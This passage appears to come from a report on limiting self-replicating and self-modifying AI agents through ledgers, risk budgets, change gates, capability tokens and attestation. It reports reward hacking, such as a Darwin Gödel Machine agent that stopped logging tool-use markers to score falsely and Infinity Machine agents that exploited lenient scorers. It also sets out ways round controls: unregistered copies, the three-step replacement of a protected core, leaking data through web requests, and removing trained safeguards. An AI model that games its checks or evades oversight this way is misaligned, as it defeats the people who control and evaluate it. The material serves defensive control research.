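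Zhu and Wang compared the protocol with simplified versions of four other rules on the same 32 cases. A rule that accepts only code identical to the old version decided 18 cases correctly, because it rejected all the legitimate changes along with the forbidden ones. A rule that checks each new generation separately against its parent's limits decided 29 correctly. Most of the cases involved a change to a single agent, though, and one of the rule's three errors was to let two children each receive the parent's grant, which an agent could exploit repeatedly.

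The tests show that the prototype follows its rules in situations its designers thought of, but no agent was trying to defeat it. The prototype also accepts callers' claimed identities without checking a signature. It describes each agent in eight fields, including its code, its memory policy and the model it uses. Anything outside those fields, which may include the prompt, can change without being recorded in the ledger. Zhu and Wang also connected the prototype to two public systems in which agents produce modified descendants, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each, the broker accepted the successor and refused its predecessor. But they tested only one descendant of each system, and they had written the Darwin Gödel Machine modification themselves.

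### Lost replies and split networks

A budget can also fail because of an ordinary network fault. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give the example of a grant that covers two payments, one by worker A and one by worker B. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost. The controller waits, then assumes that A has crashed and refunds A's unit, which B spends. A's original payment also goes through, so the workers have made three payments with a budget for two.

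If a launcher asks a remote machine to start a copy of an agent and gets no reply, the copy may or may not be running. If the launcher takes back the units for that copy after a timeout, it may end up with an extra copy.

Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep charging for an uncertain action until someone establishes what happened. At every moment, the ledger must satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

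The system quarantines a unit of the budget when it sends out the action that the unit authorizes. The unit becomes available again only if an authoritative record proves that the action did not happen and no longer can. If nobody can ever find out whether it happened or still could, the unit is forfeited, and waiting longer never restores it. This rule is safe but wasteful, because a system with unreliable machines would gradually lose its budget to unanswered requests, and someone would have to issue more units.

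Network failures also limit how flexible a budget can be. Suppose a fault separates two data centres while 5 units, enough for one copy, remain unallocated. Neither centre can check whether the other has used them. If both may use them, there could be one copy too many, and if neither may, the units are useless until the network recovers. Zhu and Wang prove that during such a split, agents can safely use only units that the system has already allocated to their side. If one centre holds 60 of the 100 units and the other holds 40, they can run 12 and 8 copies respectively without communicating, and the total cannot exceed 20. However, the first centre cannot start a thirteenth copy until the network recovers, even if the other has unused units.

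### Budgets for risk

A limit on the number of copies treats a copy that reads files in a sealed container the same as one that can deploy code to customers. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Molly Wang (2026) proposes a risk budget that shrinks only when a copy gets approval for an irreversible action or for a permission that could enable one. Copies in a sandbox, where outside controls prevent them from causing the harm in question, use none of this budget. Wang calls this approach progressive risk vesting.

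The budget, *δ*, is the highest acceptable probability of a catastrophe, which the operator has to define. Before approving action number *i*, the system must find a number *a<sub>i</sub>* such that the probability of that action causing a catastrophe, given everything known at the time, is at most *a<sub>i</sub>*. It subtracts *a<sub>i</sub>* from the budget and refuses any action that the budget can't cover. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

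P(any catastrophe) ≤ *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + … ≤ *δ*

With a risk budget of 1%, the system could approve five actions that each carry a risk of at most 0.2%. The 1% limit holds even if the same fault causes several copies to fail together. Agents can also divide the budget among their helpers, as long as nobody can copy it.

A parent agent can explore more options if its helpers draw on its risk budget when they act rather than when they start. In a simulation, Wang gave a parent agent a risk budget of 5% and let it choose the most promising of several helpers to act. When 1 percentage point was deducted for every helper started, the parent could have at most five. When it was deducted only for the chosen helper, the best number was 14, and the average result was almost 6% better.

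Wang also applies the branching calculation to authority. If each agent with real authority starts *m* helpers in a sandbox, and a share *s* of them receive authority, then the number that matters is *ms*. An agent can start three helpers each time without authority spreading indefinitely, as long as fewer than a third of them receive it on average. Wang calculated the probability of any catastrophe in the whole family if each authorised agent has a 0.5% chance of causing one:

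| Authorised helpers per authorised agent (*ms*) | Probability of any catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2% |
| 1.0 | 9.7% |
| 1.4 | 51.9% |

For *ms* = 1.4, making each agent 500 times safer lowers the last figure only to 51.1%. In this model, a family that grows forever will eventually include an agent that causes a catastrophe, however small each agent's chance of causing one. Real families are finite, and Wang describes the model as a diagnostic tool, not a literal description of deployed agents.

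Wang assumes that the values of *a<sub>i</sub>* are valid and does not show how to obtain them, which is the difficult part. Using the average risk across helpers can understate the danger. Suppose half of all helpers are harmless and the other half each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so that the average is 1%. If the parent mostly passes on requests from the dangerous half, perhaps because it finds them harder to handle itself, the true risk of the actions it submits is close to 2%. A system that counts 1% for each action will then exceed its risk budget without detecting it. Nobody can reliably estimate this risk for a language model's next action, so a risk budget is currently much harder to enforce than a limit on copies.

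A risk budget does not replace a limit on the number of copies, because even harmless copies in a sandbox can multiply until they use up all the available computing power. Wang writes that systems need separate limits on computing and on the number of agents running at once. A company might sensibly combine a generous risk budget for copies in sealed containers with a much smaller one for copies with access to the outside.

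### Copies that nobody registered

A ledger can count only the copies registered in it. Zhu and Wang assume that every generation is registered before it becomes active, and they limit their results to actions that pass through the broker. An agent that starts a copy without going through the broker does not have to give it any units. The copy has no budget and the broker will refuse its requests, but it can still do anything that does not require the broker's approval.

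How easily an agent can start a copy of itself depends on what starting one requires. Takashita had a commercial coding agent list the tools available to it in one session and classify what each could do. It listed 143 tools, six of which could start another agent. By the agent's own account, removing those six would have removed the ability, because starting an agent required a credential that its command line did not have. Removing the dedicated tools for starting ordinary programs would not have prevented the agent from starting them, since it could also do so from the command line. If an agent can run commands on a machine that holds its weights, it can start a copy as it would any ordinary program.

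Timed restarts can also cause miscounts. Takashita's inventory included tools that schedule the agent to restart later. If an agent schedules a restart and then stops, a ledger that counts only running agents would release its units, and other copies might be using them when it restarts. The ledger has to either keep the units reserved or make the restarting agent obtain new ones before it can run.

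Sealed containers, credentials and careful accounting can stop an agent from exploiting these gaps. They are much less effective against an operator who has the weights and can start a hundred unregistered copies on another machine while the ledger still lists no more than 20.

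## Limiting how an agent can change itself

A ledger can count an agent's copies without examining what each one does. Self-modification is harder to limit, because most changes to an agent's prompts, tools or code are harmless and some are useful. Several systems from 2026 let the agent rewrite part of itself, but keep everything used to evaluate or restrain it out of its reach and check each change before it takes effect.

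### A core, an editable region and a gate

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with this design. Its editable part, the "genome", holds prompts, tools, lessons from past runs, and the procedure for proposing changes. Its fixed part, the "kernel", holds the scoring programs, hidden test data, budget, version history, and rules for accepting changes. The agent may edit anything it could have a legitimate reason to change, but it may not edit anything that would let it alter its own score.

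*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides a theorem-proving agent in the same way. The agent may rewrite its workflow, prompts and tools, but not the program that checks its proofs using Lean, a programming language that can verify mathematical proofs. Over 15 generations of changes, the agents' success rate on 244 separate test problems rose from 12.7% to 45.1%. An agent can therefore improve even when a fixed core prevents it from changing how improvement is judged.

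A gate sits between the two parts. It is an enforcement point that every change must pass before it takes effect. The coding company's launcher is a simple gate, because it starts only versions whose hash an engineer has approved. More elaborate gates do much of the checking before anyone asks the engineer to approve a change.

### One change from proposal to rollback

Suppose the company's coding agent keeps losing time to tests that fail at random, and writes itself a tool that reruns them. With a full gate, the change would go through six steps:

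1. **Hash.** The agent writes the change to a separate copy of its code. The gate checks that only permitted files differ and computes a hash of the new version. Every later step refers to that hash, so the agent cannot get one version approved and then activate another. Ganesan's kernel allows changes to at most 12 files, and the proposal must predict which problems it will fix.
2. **Isolated test.** The gate runs the new version in a sealed container without network access or credentials, to see whether it works at all.
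3. **Outside evaluation.** The core runs the old and new versions on a set of tasks, including some that the agent has never seen, and records the results itself. Ganesan's kernel rejects a change if the score drops by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or if the cost rises to more than 1.5 times the old version's.
4. **Approval.** An engineer or a fixed rule accepts the hash. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, describes a system that may make its own policy stricter without asking, but needs a person to approve any change that loosens it. Ganesan's kernel holds back any change that raises the score by more than 0.3 until a person has reviewed it, presumably because so large a gain may be a scoring error.
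5. **Activation.** The launcher stops the old version and starts the new one, which should receive only the authority the old one had left, as in Zhu and Wang's protocol.
6. **Rollback.** The core keeps the old version so that an engineer can restore it if a fault appears later. This restores the agent's files, but it cannot recall an email or a payment.

The evaluation needs more tasks than one might expect. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, consider a gate that compares up to *K* candidates with the current version in each of *T* rounds, using *m* new tasks per round. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, no candidate's true gain falls short of its measured gain by more than

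√(2 ln(*KT*/*δ*) / *m*)

The gate should accept a candidate only if its measured gain exceeds this margin. With five candidates in each of 20 rounds and *δ* = 5%, a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 1,520 new tasks per round. The formula is cautious, and fewer tasks may be enough in practice. But Ganesan's gate used only five tasks and ran each once. With five tasks, the margin is above 100 percentage points even for a single candidate, so no result could pass under this rule.

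Wei and colleagues also require new tasks each round. If the gate reuses tasks, the results of earlier rounds influence later proposals, and the agent's changes can gradually fit those particular tasks even if the agent never sees them.

### How a program can replace its own core

None of these steps helps if the agent can write to the core. It might seem that a program could not replace the part of itself that does the replacing, at least while it is running. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang show in their kernel-handoff lemma that this is only partly true. A program can't overwrite the instruction it is currently executing with arbitrary content and carry on working, but it can replace its whole core in three steps:

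1. It saves the code of the new core as ordinary data, which has no effect yet.
2. It changes the setting that determines where execution starts, so that the new core takes over at the next stage.
3. It overwrites the old core, which is now inactive.

The program still works after every step, and it can install any core this way, including one without the old core's safeguards. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that a safeguard can hold unconditionally only if something outside the program enforces it, such as a separate runtime, hardware or an institution.

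The lemma applies to programs that can read and write all of their own code, and it does not show that any agent would try this. In practice, it means that protecting the core's files is not enough. If the company's gate only checked for edits to its own file, it would allow the first two steps and would have lost control by the third. So the company also has to protect the start-up script and any setting that determines which gate runs. Many agents don't even keep their controls separate from the agent itself. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) write in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* that the dominant approach puts controls, such as system prompts, inside the agent's own runtime.

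### From proofs to tests

The strictest form of evaluation is a proof, which Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires before it changes its own code. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the program starts with axioms about its hardware, its code and the value of different outcomes. While doing its ordinary work, it searches for a proof that rewriting part of its code now has a higher expected value than carrying on as before. Carrying on includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine doesn't accept a small gain that would prevent a larger one.

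Such a proof shows only that a change serves the goal stated in the axioms, not that the change is harmless to others. If the axioms assign value only to sales, the machine might prove that it should remove its own spending limit. Such proofs are also extremely hard to find in a complicated environment. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that no feasible version of the machine could be built until powerful language-model agents appeared.

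The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) is the best known of the later designs that rely on tests. It starts with a coding agent that writes modified versions of itself. The system tests these versions on programming tasks and adds them to an archive, from which it chooses the parents of further versions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the archive lets the system explore several lines of descent in parallel.

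In one experiment, researchers wanted the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. They checked for this using markers in the agent's logs that indicated tool use. One version of the agent stopped logging the markers, despite instructions not to change them, and scored highly without solving the problem. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agent, and they found this kind of cheating was more common when the program was not hidden.

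Hiding the program was not enough because its input came from code that the agent could edit. A core therefore has to include both the evaluator and its sources of information. Ganesan's kernel, for example, records tool calls itself instead of relying on the agent's account of what it ran.

Outsiders may also be able to influence the tests. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studies an attacker who cannot edit the agent but can supply tasks for its self-improvement. The attacker wants later versions to write insecure code in unrelated work. A company that downloads test tasks from a public site would have to consider this risk even if nobody could alter its gate.

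Theorem proving avoids many of these problems because Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Li and colleagues' runtime ignores the agent's report of success, rechecks the proof, and rejects commands that could substitute a different theorem. No comparable tool can check whether an agent has become less safe.

### Scoring errors inside a protected kernel

Ganesan applied the Infinity Machine to fourteen research problems over six days in October 2026, and it improved on the best published results for four open problems in quantum information. Its agents also exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round. One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent reduced the parameter count from five to one by writing the other four parameters into the code as constants. Another agent, searching for planets in telescope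 data, submitted 240 single dips in a star's brightness after finding that the scoring program didn't cap the credit for them.

Two of the scoring programs remained exploitable for a full round before Ganesan repaired them. He saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape a container, though he did not search the records systematically for one. The agents did not need to break into the kernel, because the mistakes were already in it and write protection does not remove an evaluator's errors.

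In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit in their own reports, so it could be found easily by reading them. Ganesan also relied on hidden data and tested each scoring program on answers known to be right or wrong. In a later series of runs without human involvement, a separate agent attacked the scoring program before the search began. None of these checks revealed that one program gave higher scores to worse answers, because they tested whether it accepted valid answers and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked answers in the right order.

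These errors affected the scoring of research problems. The gate for changes to the agent itself has tested only one change, a set of four lessons the system drew from earlier runs. The lessons raised the score on one group of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944. The old version already had a perfect score on the held-out tasks, so those tasks could show a loss but not a gain. The new version cost 2.02 times as much to run, so the gate rejected it. All the discoveries therefore came from the original genome, and Ganesan writes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

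Ganesan made the most important changes himself. They included new search strategies that count, under his own rules, as changes to the kernel, which the agents could not modify.

### How L3M limits the tools that agents write

A gate that judges whether a change is good can be wrong. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) avoids that judgement for many changes by limiting what the changed agent is permitted to do. L3M is a harness developed at Amazon and written in Lean. Each agent has a grant, a list of permissions issued by a person or a parent agent. An agent can issue grants to the agents it starts, but not to itself.

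When an agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission in its grant. A file token specifies directories, and a network token specifies websites. (Security engineers call such tokens "capabilities", a term unrelated to the agent's abilities.) Every function that accesses a file, a website or another program requires the matching token as an input, and only the module that defines a type of token can create tokens of that type.

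For example, the function that fetches a web page takes a network token and an address. The compiler rejects code that calls this function without the token. If the code has a token, the function checks that the address belongs to a permitted website before sending anything. A malicious web page may cause the model to request something else, but the page cannot supply the missing token.

Agents extend themselves by writing small Lean programs. Suppose an agent has to collect every "to do" comment in a large project. It could open the files one by one, using the model each time, or write a program that searches them all and returns a summary. The program becomes a new tool the next time the agent starts, without anyone's approval, if it passes three checks:

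- It must have a restricted form, with no unsafe functions, no code that creates tokens and no unproved assumptions. L3M checks the basic form before compiling the program, because compiling Lean code can itself run code.
- It must list the kinds of access it uses, from a menu of eleven. The compiler rejects the program if it uses any that it did not list.
- The agent's tokens must cover everything on that list.

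The only action the search program lists is reading files, so it can't send them anywhere. A program can also start other agents, but those agents go through the usual check that their grants are no wider than their parent's.

Eisenach and colleagues proved some properties of these checks in Lean and say which parts rest on something else:

| Aim | What they proved | What remains outside the proof |
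|---|---|---|
| File tools stay inside the agent's directories | The check rejects any path that leads out | L3M checks links between directories only while running |
| Agents cannot widen their own authority | No agent can issue a grant to itself, and a new agent's grant does not exceed its parent's | A person can grant more later |
| An agent gets tokens only for its permissions | L3M creates no token that the grant does not justify | A check on the source code, not a proof, prevents forged tokens |
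| Self-written tools add no authority | Everything the tool refers to directly is on an approved list | L3M trusts the compiler and the code behind the approved functions |
| Budgets cannot grow | One batch of loans to new agents stays within the parent's budget | Later loans and repayments |
| File edits are reversible | Undoing an edit restores the old contents | The storage system returns what L3M saved |

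No theorem covers a whole session. For a deliberately malicious program, confinement depends on the design and on tests. Eisenach and colleagues also trust the Linux operating system, the company that supplies the model, and the person who writes the first grant. If that person includes a permission called "wild", the agent gets an unrestricted command line and could edit its own grant with a single command. By default, a second model reviews each such command, and L3M refers the command to a person only if the two models cannot agree. Eisenach and colleagues call this review an additional defence, not a boundary.

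L3M was tested on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, with three attempts per task. Every setup used the same model, Claude Opus 5.

| Setup | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with all permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command line and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with only reversible or limited tools | 27.0% |
| The same, without self-written tools | 24.3% |

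Eisenach and colleagues conclude that agents can do about two thirds of the command-line work with the safer tools alone. The share is closer to half when measured by successful attempts instead of tasks (18 compared with 34). They attribute the gap between L3M and Claude Code to a lack of tuning.

Agents that could write their own tools succeeded on 27.0% of the 37 tasks, compared with 24.3% for those that could not, a difference of one task. They also used more tokens per successful attempt, 7.7 million compared with 6.2 million, although nobody had tuned their instructions to encourage tool-writing. None of these runs tested whether an attacker could get around the restrictions.

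### More capability with the same authority

Eisenach and colleagues summarise their idea as "Capability grows; authority does not." Their proofs and design support the claim about authority well. Their experiment barely shows growth in capability, but Li and colleagues' theorem provers more than tripled their success rate with a fixed core, which shows that substantial growth is possible.

However, a more capable agent can do more harm with the same permissions. Eisenach and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to read payroll data and fetch a public web page. It could encode the data in its web requests, and the network token would not stop it because it limits only which sites the agent contacts. An improved agent might easily do this even if a weaker version might never manage it. The budget that agents lend each other is measured in calls to the model, and a self-written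 tool can process thousands of files without making one. The same budget therefore allows more activity once the agent has better tools.

One remedy is to divide the permissions between two agents, so that a private agent has the private data but no network access, and a researcher agent has network access but no private data. If the private agent can influence the researcher only through messages totalling *k* bytes, no more than 8*k* bits of private information can leave, however many pages the researcher visits. This limit holds only if the messages have a fixed length and nothing else, such as their timing, carries information. L3M does not yet enforce such a limit.

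An operator who relies on fixed authority should therefore grant only permissions that would be acceptable for a much more capable agent than the present one. Few operators are likely to do this, since they usually have a particular agent and task in mind.

L3M does not satisfy the written bans on self-improvement. The Beijing statement requires human approval and assistance for self-improvement, but an L3M agent can write itself a useful tool that nobody has approved. The original grant approved access to files and websites, not improvements, so it does not count as advance approval of the tool. Under the Pro-Human declaration, even explicit approval would not be enough.

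L3M replaces the ban with a different rule, that no change an agent makes to itself may add to its permissions. A computer can largely check this rule before a new tool runs, which it can't do for a ban on becoming more capable. How well the new rule serves the purposes of the ban varies:

- It helps to keep agents under control, because an improved agent still cannot give itself access to another machine.
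- It does little to keep safety tests valid, because a known set of permissions does not show how the agent will use a new tool.
- It hardly addresses the concern that AI research will outpace human oversight. A laboratory that wants its agents to do research will give them the authority to do it.

A company could require a person to approve the hash of every new tool. L3M already has this rule for certain build scripts. An agent may edit one, but L3M runs it only after a person has approved its exact contents, and any later edit cancels the approval. L3M also lets each agent rewrite its own copy of its role instructions, but only a person can change the shared version that new agents start from.

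### Which kinds of self-change a gate can reach

Of the four layers of self-modification, tools and the harness are best suited to a gate. They consist of files that a program can hash, test and restore. People can also read them and compare versions, whereas explaining the difference between two sets of weights may require further experiments, as Wei and colleagues point out.

A gate can also cover memory and prompts if the core stores them, but agents change these far more often. Ganesan's single evaluation took 57 minutes and cost $8.22. At that speed, a gate handling one change at a time could process about 25 a day, too few for an agent that updates its notes every few minutes. Tallam (2026) argues more generally in *Layered Mutability* that self-change is harder to govern when it is rapid and difficult to reverse. A practical compromise is to let the agent write its notes freely and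 restrict what it can do after reading them.

The launcher can block unapproved weights by refusing to load any file without an approved hash, provided that the agent has no other way to run a model. The hash shows that the weights have changed but not what the change does, so approval depends heavily on tests. If another company hosts the model, the weights never pass through the operator's gate, so that company could update the model and change how the agent behaves without changing any file the operator has approved.

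A gate that checks only changes to the existing agent does not stop it from training a successor, because training leaves the existing agent unchanged. In one of the Infinity Machine's research tasks, agents trained small language models on a rented processor and improved on the model they started from. The kernel scored these models like any other solution and did not treat them as changes to the agent. They had at most 20 million parameters and could not replace the agents that trained them, but such a gate would treat a real successor the same way.

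The company can close this gap by sending the training job through the gate. The core would hold the only credential for the company's processors and release it only for an approved combination of training code, data and computing time. The launcher would then refuse to start the resulting model until it had passed separate tests and its hash had been approved. An agent that could rent processors elsewhere would avoid both checks, and stopping it would depend on the cloud company's limits on training.

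## Operators who can modify the code

Launchers, ledgers and gates can hold an agent to a rule that its operator wants to keep. An operator who does not want the rule can usually delete it. The main argument against enforcing a ban by protocol has three premises:

1. The operator controls the machine on which the check runs.
2. Whoever controls the machine can remove the check.
3. The agent works as well without it.

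If all three are true, the check restrains only operators who choose to leave it in place, so a ban enforced in software would bind unwilling operators no better than a written policy.

Despite this argument, such checks still restrain the agents of operators who are willing to keep them. But someone who sets out to build an agent that spreads by itself will delete them first.

When a developer hosts the model, an operator cannot remove the checks in its code, but the developer still can. Removing a check is harmless if doing so also deprives the agent of something it needs to run, such as its weights. If the agent still runs, how much it can do without the check depends largely on whether outside services will deal with it.

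### Automaton's "immutable" constitution

Conway Research's *Automaton* is an open-source agent that is meant to earn the money it runs on. Its creator, Sigil Wen, announced it on February 17, 2026, as the first AI to earn its existence, improve itself and replicate without a human, according to CryptoRank. Each automaton pays for its server and its use of a language model from a cryptocurrency wallet, and stops when the balance reaches zero. It can edit its own source code while running. If it earns enough, it can start a child by setting up another server, funding a new wallet and writing the child's first instructions.

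Every automaton also has a constitution of three laws. It must never harm anyone, even to survive. It must earn its living by honest work, and it must not deceive, though it owes nothing to strangers. Automatons are designed to copy themselves, and none of the laws forbids it. Conway Research describes the constitution as "immutable" and says every child receives it. The agent cannot modify protected files, including the constitution, and the software logs every change the agent makes to itself.

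These protections are designed to restrict the agent, not the person who runs it. Conway Research publishes the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it, and GitHub hosts a copy under another user's account. An operator who dislikes the first law can edit the constitution file before starting the first agent. Because each parent passes on its constitution, all of that agent's descendants will start with the edited version. The log doesn't prevent this either, because it is stored in a folder on a machine that the operator may control.

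Even the original constitution is only text that a model reads, so it has an effect only if the model follows it. An automaton would keep all its capabilities if the constitution were removed. Premise 3 therefore holds for the software itself, though an automaton still needs to buy computing from someone.

Conway Research has its own cloud, where agents can rent servers and use models such as Claude and GPT without a human account. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* notes that nobody had yet verified whether the cloud works at a meaningful scale. The company could in principle refuse service to agents with an altered constitution, but it mentions no such check in its description of the project.

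### Safeguards trained into the weights

An operator can delete a constitution in seconds because it is a separate file. Behavior that the developer has trained into the weights is harder to remove. If the developer had trained a model to refuse to copy itself, an operator would have to retrain the model to remove that refusal.

So far, such safeguards have not resisted removal well. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to increase the amount of training and data required. People have already published thousands of text models retrained specifically to disable safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that safeguards are much easier to remove from models with downloadable weights than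 from hosted ones.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 downloadable models against nine kinds of modification. It scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied with harmful requests, and counted only modifications that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. Every model reached at least 0.74 under at least one modification, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened. Hossain and colleagues also note that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of retraining, whereas the best defences tested by outsiders have lasted only several hundred.

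Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained this way resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, more than ten times as many as the best alternatives. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls data filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far.

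Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the advantage of filtering could disappear or reverse, depending on how the attacker prepared the model. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance. Their training runs were far shorter than 10,000 steps, so they did not test how long filtering would delay an attacker willing to train for longer.

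Filtering would probably not help much against self-copying even if it worked as first reported. To copy itself, an agent needs to know how to move files, rent servers and start programs. Any coding agent needs the same knowledge, so a developer can't remove it and still sell a useful product. The remaining safeguard is a disposition not to use the knowledge for copying. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to give durable protection when it removes whole scientific fields, but not when it targets dispositions such as refusing harmful requests.

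Operators willing to keep a safeguard can also lose it by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that retraining a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards. A company that adapts a model to its own programming style might therefore unknowingly weaken the model's trained reluctance to copy itself. Tse and colleagues expect deliberate misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining such models takes a lot of computing power and skill.

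A developer that discovers a weakness in a model after releasing it for download cannot repair the copies people already have. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month.

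Tse and colleagues nevertheless leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. The replication experiments give some reason to doubt this. Agents could make complete copies of themselves only when they had their own weights. In Anthropic's household-device test, the agent directing the installations ran on GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from Z.AI, a co-author of the framework.

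### How attestation works

Premise 2 matters because a modified agent usually has everything the original had. Attestation can change this by letting an outsider withhold something essential until a machine has proved which code it loaded. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem attestation addresses, which is that organisations sometimes say they are running one program when others suspect they are running another.

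Suppose an AI developer lets the coding company run a model on the company's own servers, but only inside an agent that obeys the three-copy rule. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on its own server. The company's processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to be closed even to the machine's owner. Starting the agent then takes five steps:

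1. **Measure the code.** The processor loads the agent's code into the protected area and computes its hash. The code cannot misreport the hash, because the processor does the calculation.
2. **Send a fresh challenge.** The developer's server sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. **Sign with a hardware key.** The agent's code generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor then signs a statement containing the hash, the random number and the public key. It signs with a key that is unique to the chip and that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
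4. **Compare with the approved list.** The developer's server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the hash belongs to an approved version.
5. **Release the secret.** The server encrypts the key to the weights so that only the holder of the agent's private key can read it. That private key exists only inside the protected area, so the company can pass the message along but cannot open it.

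If the company changes the limit from three to thirty, the hash changes and the server refuses at step 4. If the company resends an old statement, the random number is wrong. It could also let the approved version answer the challenge and then pass the reply to a modified version, but the modified version would not have the private key.

A company that owns the machine can still delete the check, but the version without the check receives no weights, so it has no model to run.

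If the company maintained the approved list itself, attestation would constrain only the agent. A developer that maintains the list can likewise use attestation to constrain its customers, but not itself. To constrain the developer, a regulator or another outsider would have to control both the list and something the developer needs.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation statement shows that a genuine processor loaded a particular program. It doesn't show that the program is safe, and an approved version with a faulty limit will pass every time. It also doesn't cover tools or notes that the agent writes after it starts, so the approved code has to check those changes itself and block any that aren't allowed.

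For a ban on copying, the more serious gap is that a statement about one machine gives no information about any other. If the company ran the same agent without protection on a second server, the first server's statement would be the same. To prove that no other copy exists, someone would have to inspect every machine that could run one.

The company can exceed the limit without modifying the code. Suppose the approved agent counts the copies it has started and stops at three. If the company starts the agent separately on two servers, each agent keeps its own count, and six copies can run. Both servers would produce valid statements.

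The developer's server can keep the count itself and release the key to no more than three live copies. The server then has to know when a copy has ended, and the company might falsely report a crash to get a replacement. One remedy is to write the approved code so that it stops after, say, 1,000 calls to the model unless the server renews its permission. The code should count calls instead of hours because the company may be able to slow down or reset the machine's clock. A copy that the company falsely reported as dead could then make at most 1,000 more calls. The company could repeat the trick, but the developer would see a suspicious number of crashes.

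Saved files create a similar problem. A processor can encrypt data so that only the same code on the same chip can read it, which engineers call sealing. The company cannot read or edit a sealed file, but it can keep an old copy and put it back. If the agent stored its remaining budget in such a file, the company could restore last week's version and undo a week of spending. It might also start two agents from the same file, each with the full amount. Budgets and counts therefore belong in an outside ledger, even when the agent runs on protected hardware.

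### When sealing closes the gap

Whether an unapproved copy matters depends on what it lacks. "Sealing" also covers the broader arrangement in which only approved code can obtain a secret, whether from a local file or a developer's server.

| Secret available only to approved code | What an unapproved copy can still do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything the original can do | Pass an attestation check |
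| The agent's signing key | Run, write code and open accounts of its own | Spend the original's money or sign in its name |
| The model's weights | Run with a different model | Run with this model |

Sealing a model's weights so that only the approved code can decrypt them prevents operators from running that model in modified agents. Every working copy of the model is then inside an approved agent, and the developer's server can count those agents. Nobody has to search other machines for copies, because a copy there would not work.

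Sealing the weights works only if nobody has stolen or published them, the approved code never reveals them, and no other model would serve the operator as well. The last condition is the hardest to maintain. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best downloadable models trail the best hosted ones by 6 to 12 months, so an operator who wants an unrestricted agent as capable as today's sealed model may only have to wait about a year.

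Sealing a signing key achieves less but works with public weights too. A blockchain is a shared record of payments that many computers keep. Whoever holds an account's private key controls the money in it, as Algithami (2026) explains in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, so a copy without the key cannot spend from that account. Sealing would also help with a weakness in Larsson's draft protocol, under which a copy that took the original's private key could present the original's certificate. If the key can't leave the protected area, a copy outside cannot take it. The copy can still create a new key, but it would start with no money or reputation.

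### The owner of the machine as the attacker

All of this depends on the processor protecting secrets from someone who may have physical access to it. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that defeated the leading trusted execution environments. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to protect against such attacks.

That position is reasonable for the product's usual purpose. A bank that rents a cloud server wants protection from other customers, intruders and the cloud company's software, and it can rely on the company's guards and locked doors to prevent physical tampering. But when an operator tries to remove a limit from an agent on its own server, nobody is guarding the server against the operator.

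Attestation is therefore more convincing when the operator rents the machine from a cloud company that keeps customers away from the hardware. Premise 1 is then not quite true, because the operator controls only part of the machine. The rule depends on the cloud company as well as the chip.

A stolen model can also do more lasting damage than a stolen signing key. If an attacker extracts one agent's key, its owner can move the money to a new account. But once an attacker publishes a model's weights, even if they were extracted from a single machine, every later copy can run without attestation, and the developer can't take the weights back. A developer with very dangerous weights would probably be unwise to send them to customers, even encrypted.

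### Agents that their operators cannot correct

Safeguards that stop an operator from making harmful changes to an agent's code also block well-intentioned ones. Suppose the coding company finds that its agent has begun deleting customers' files. It can write a repair in ten minutes, but the repaired version has a new hash, and the developer's server will not release the weights until someone at the developer approves that version. If the developer has gone out of business, nobody can approve it.

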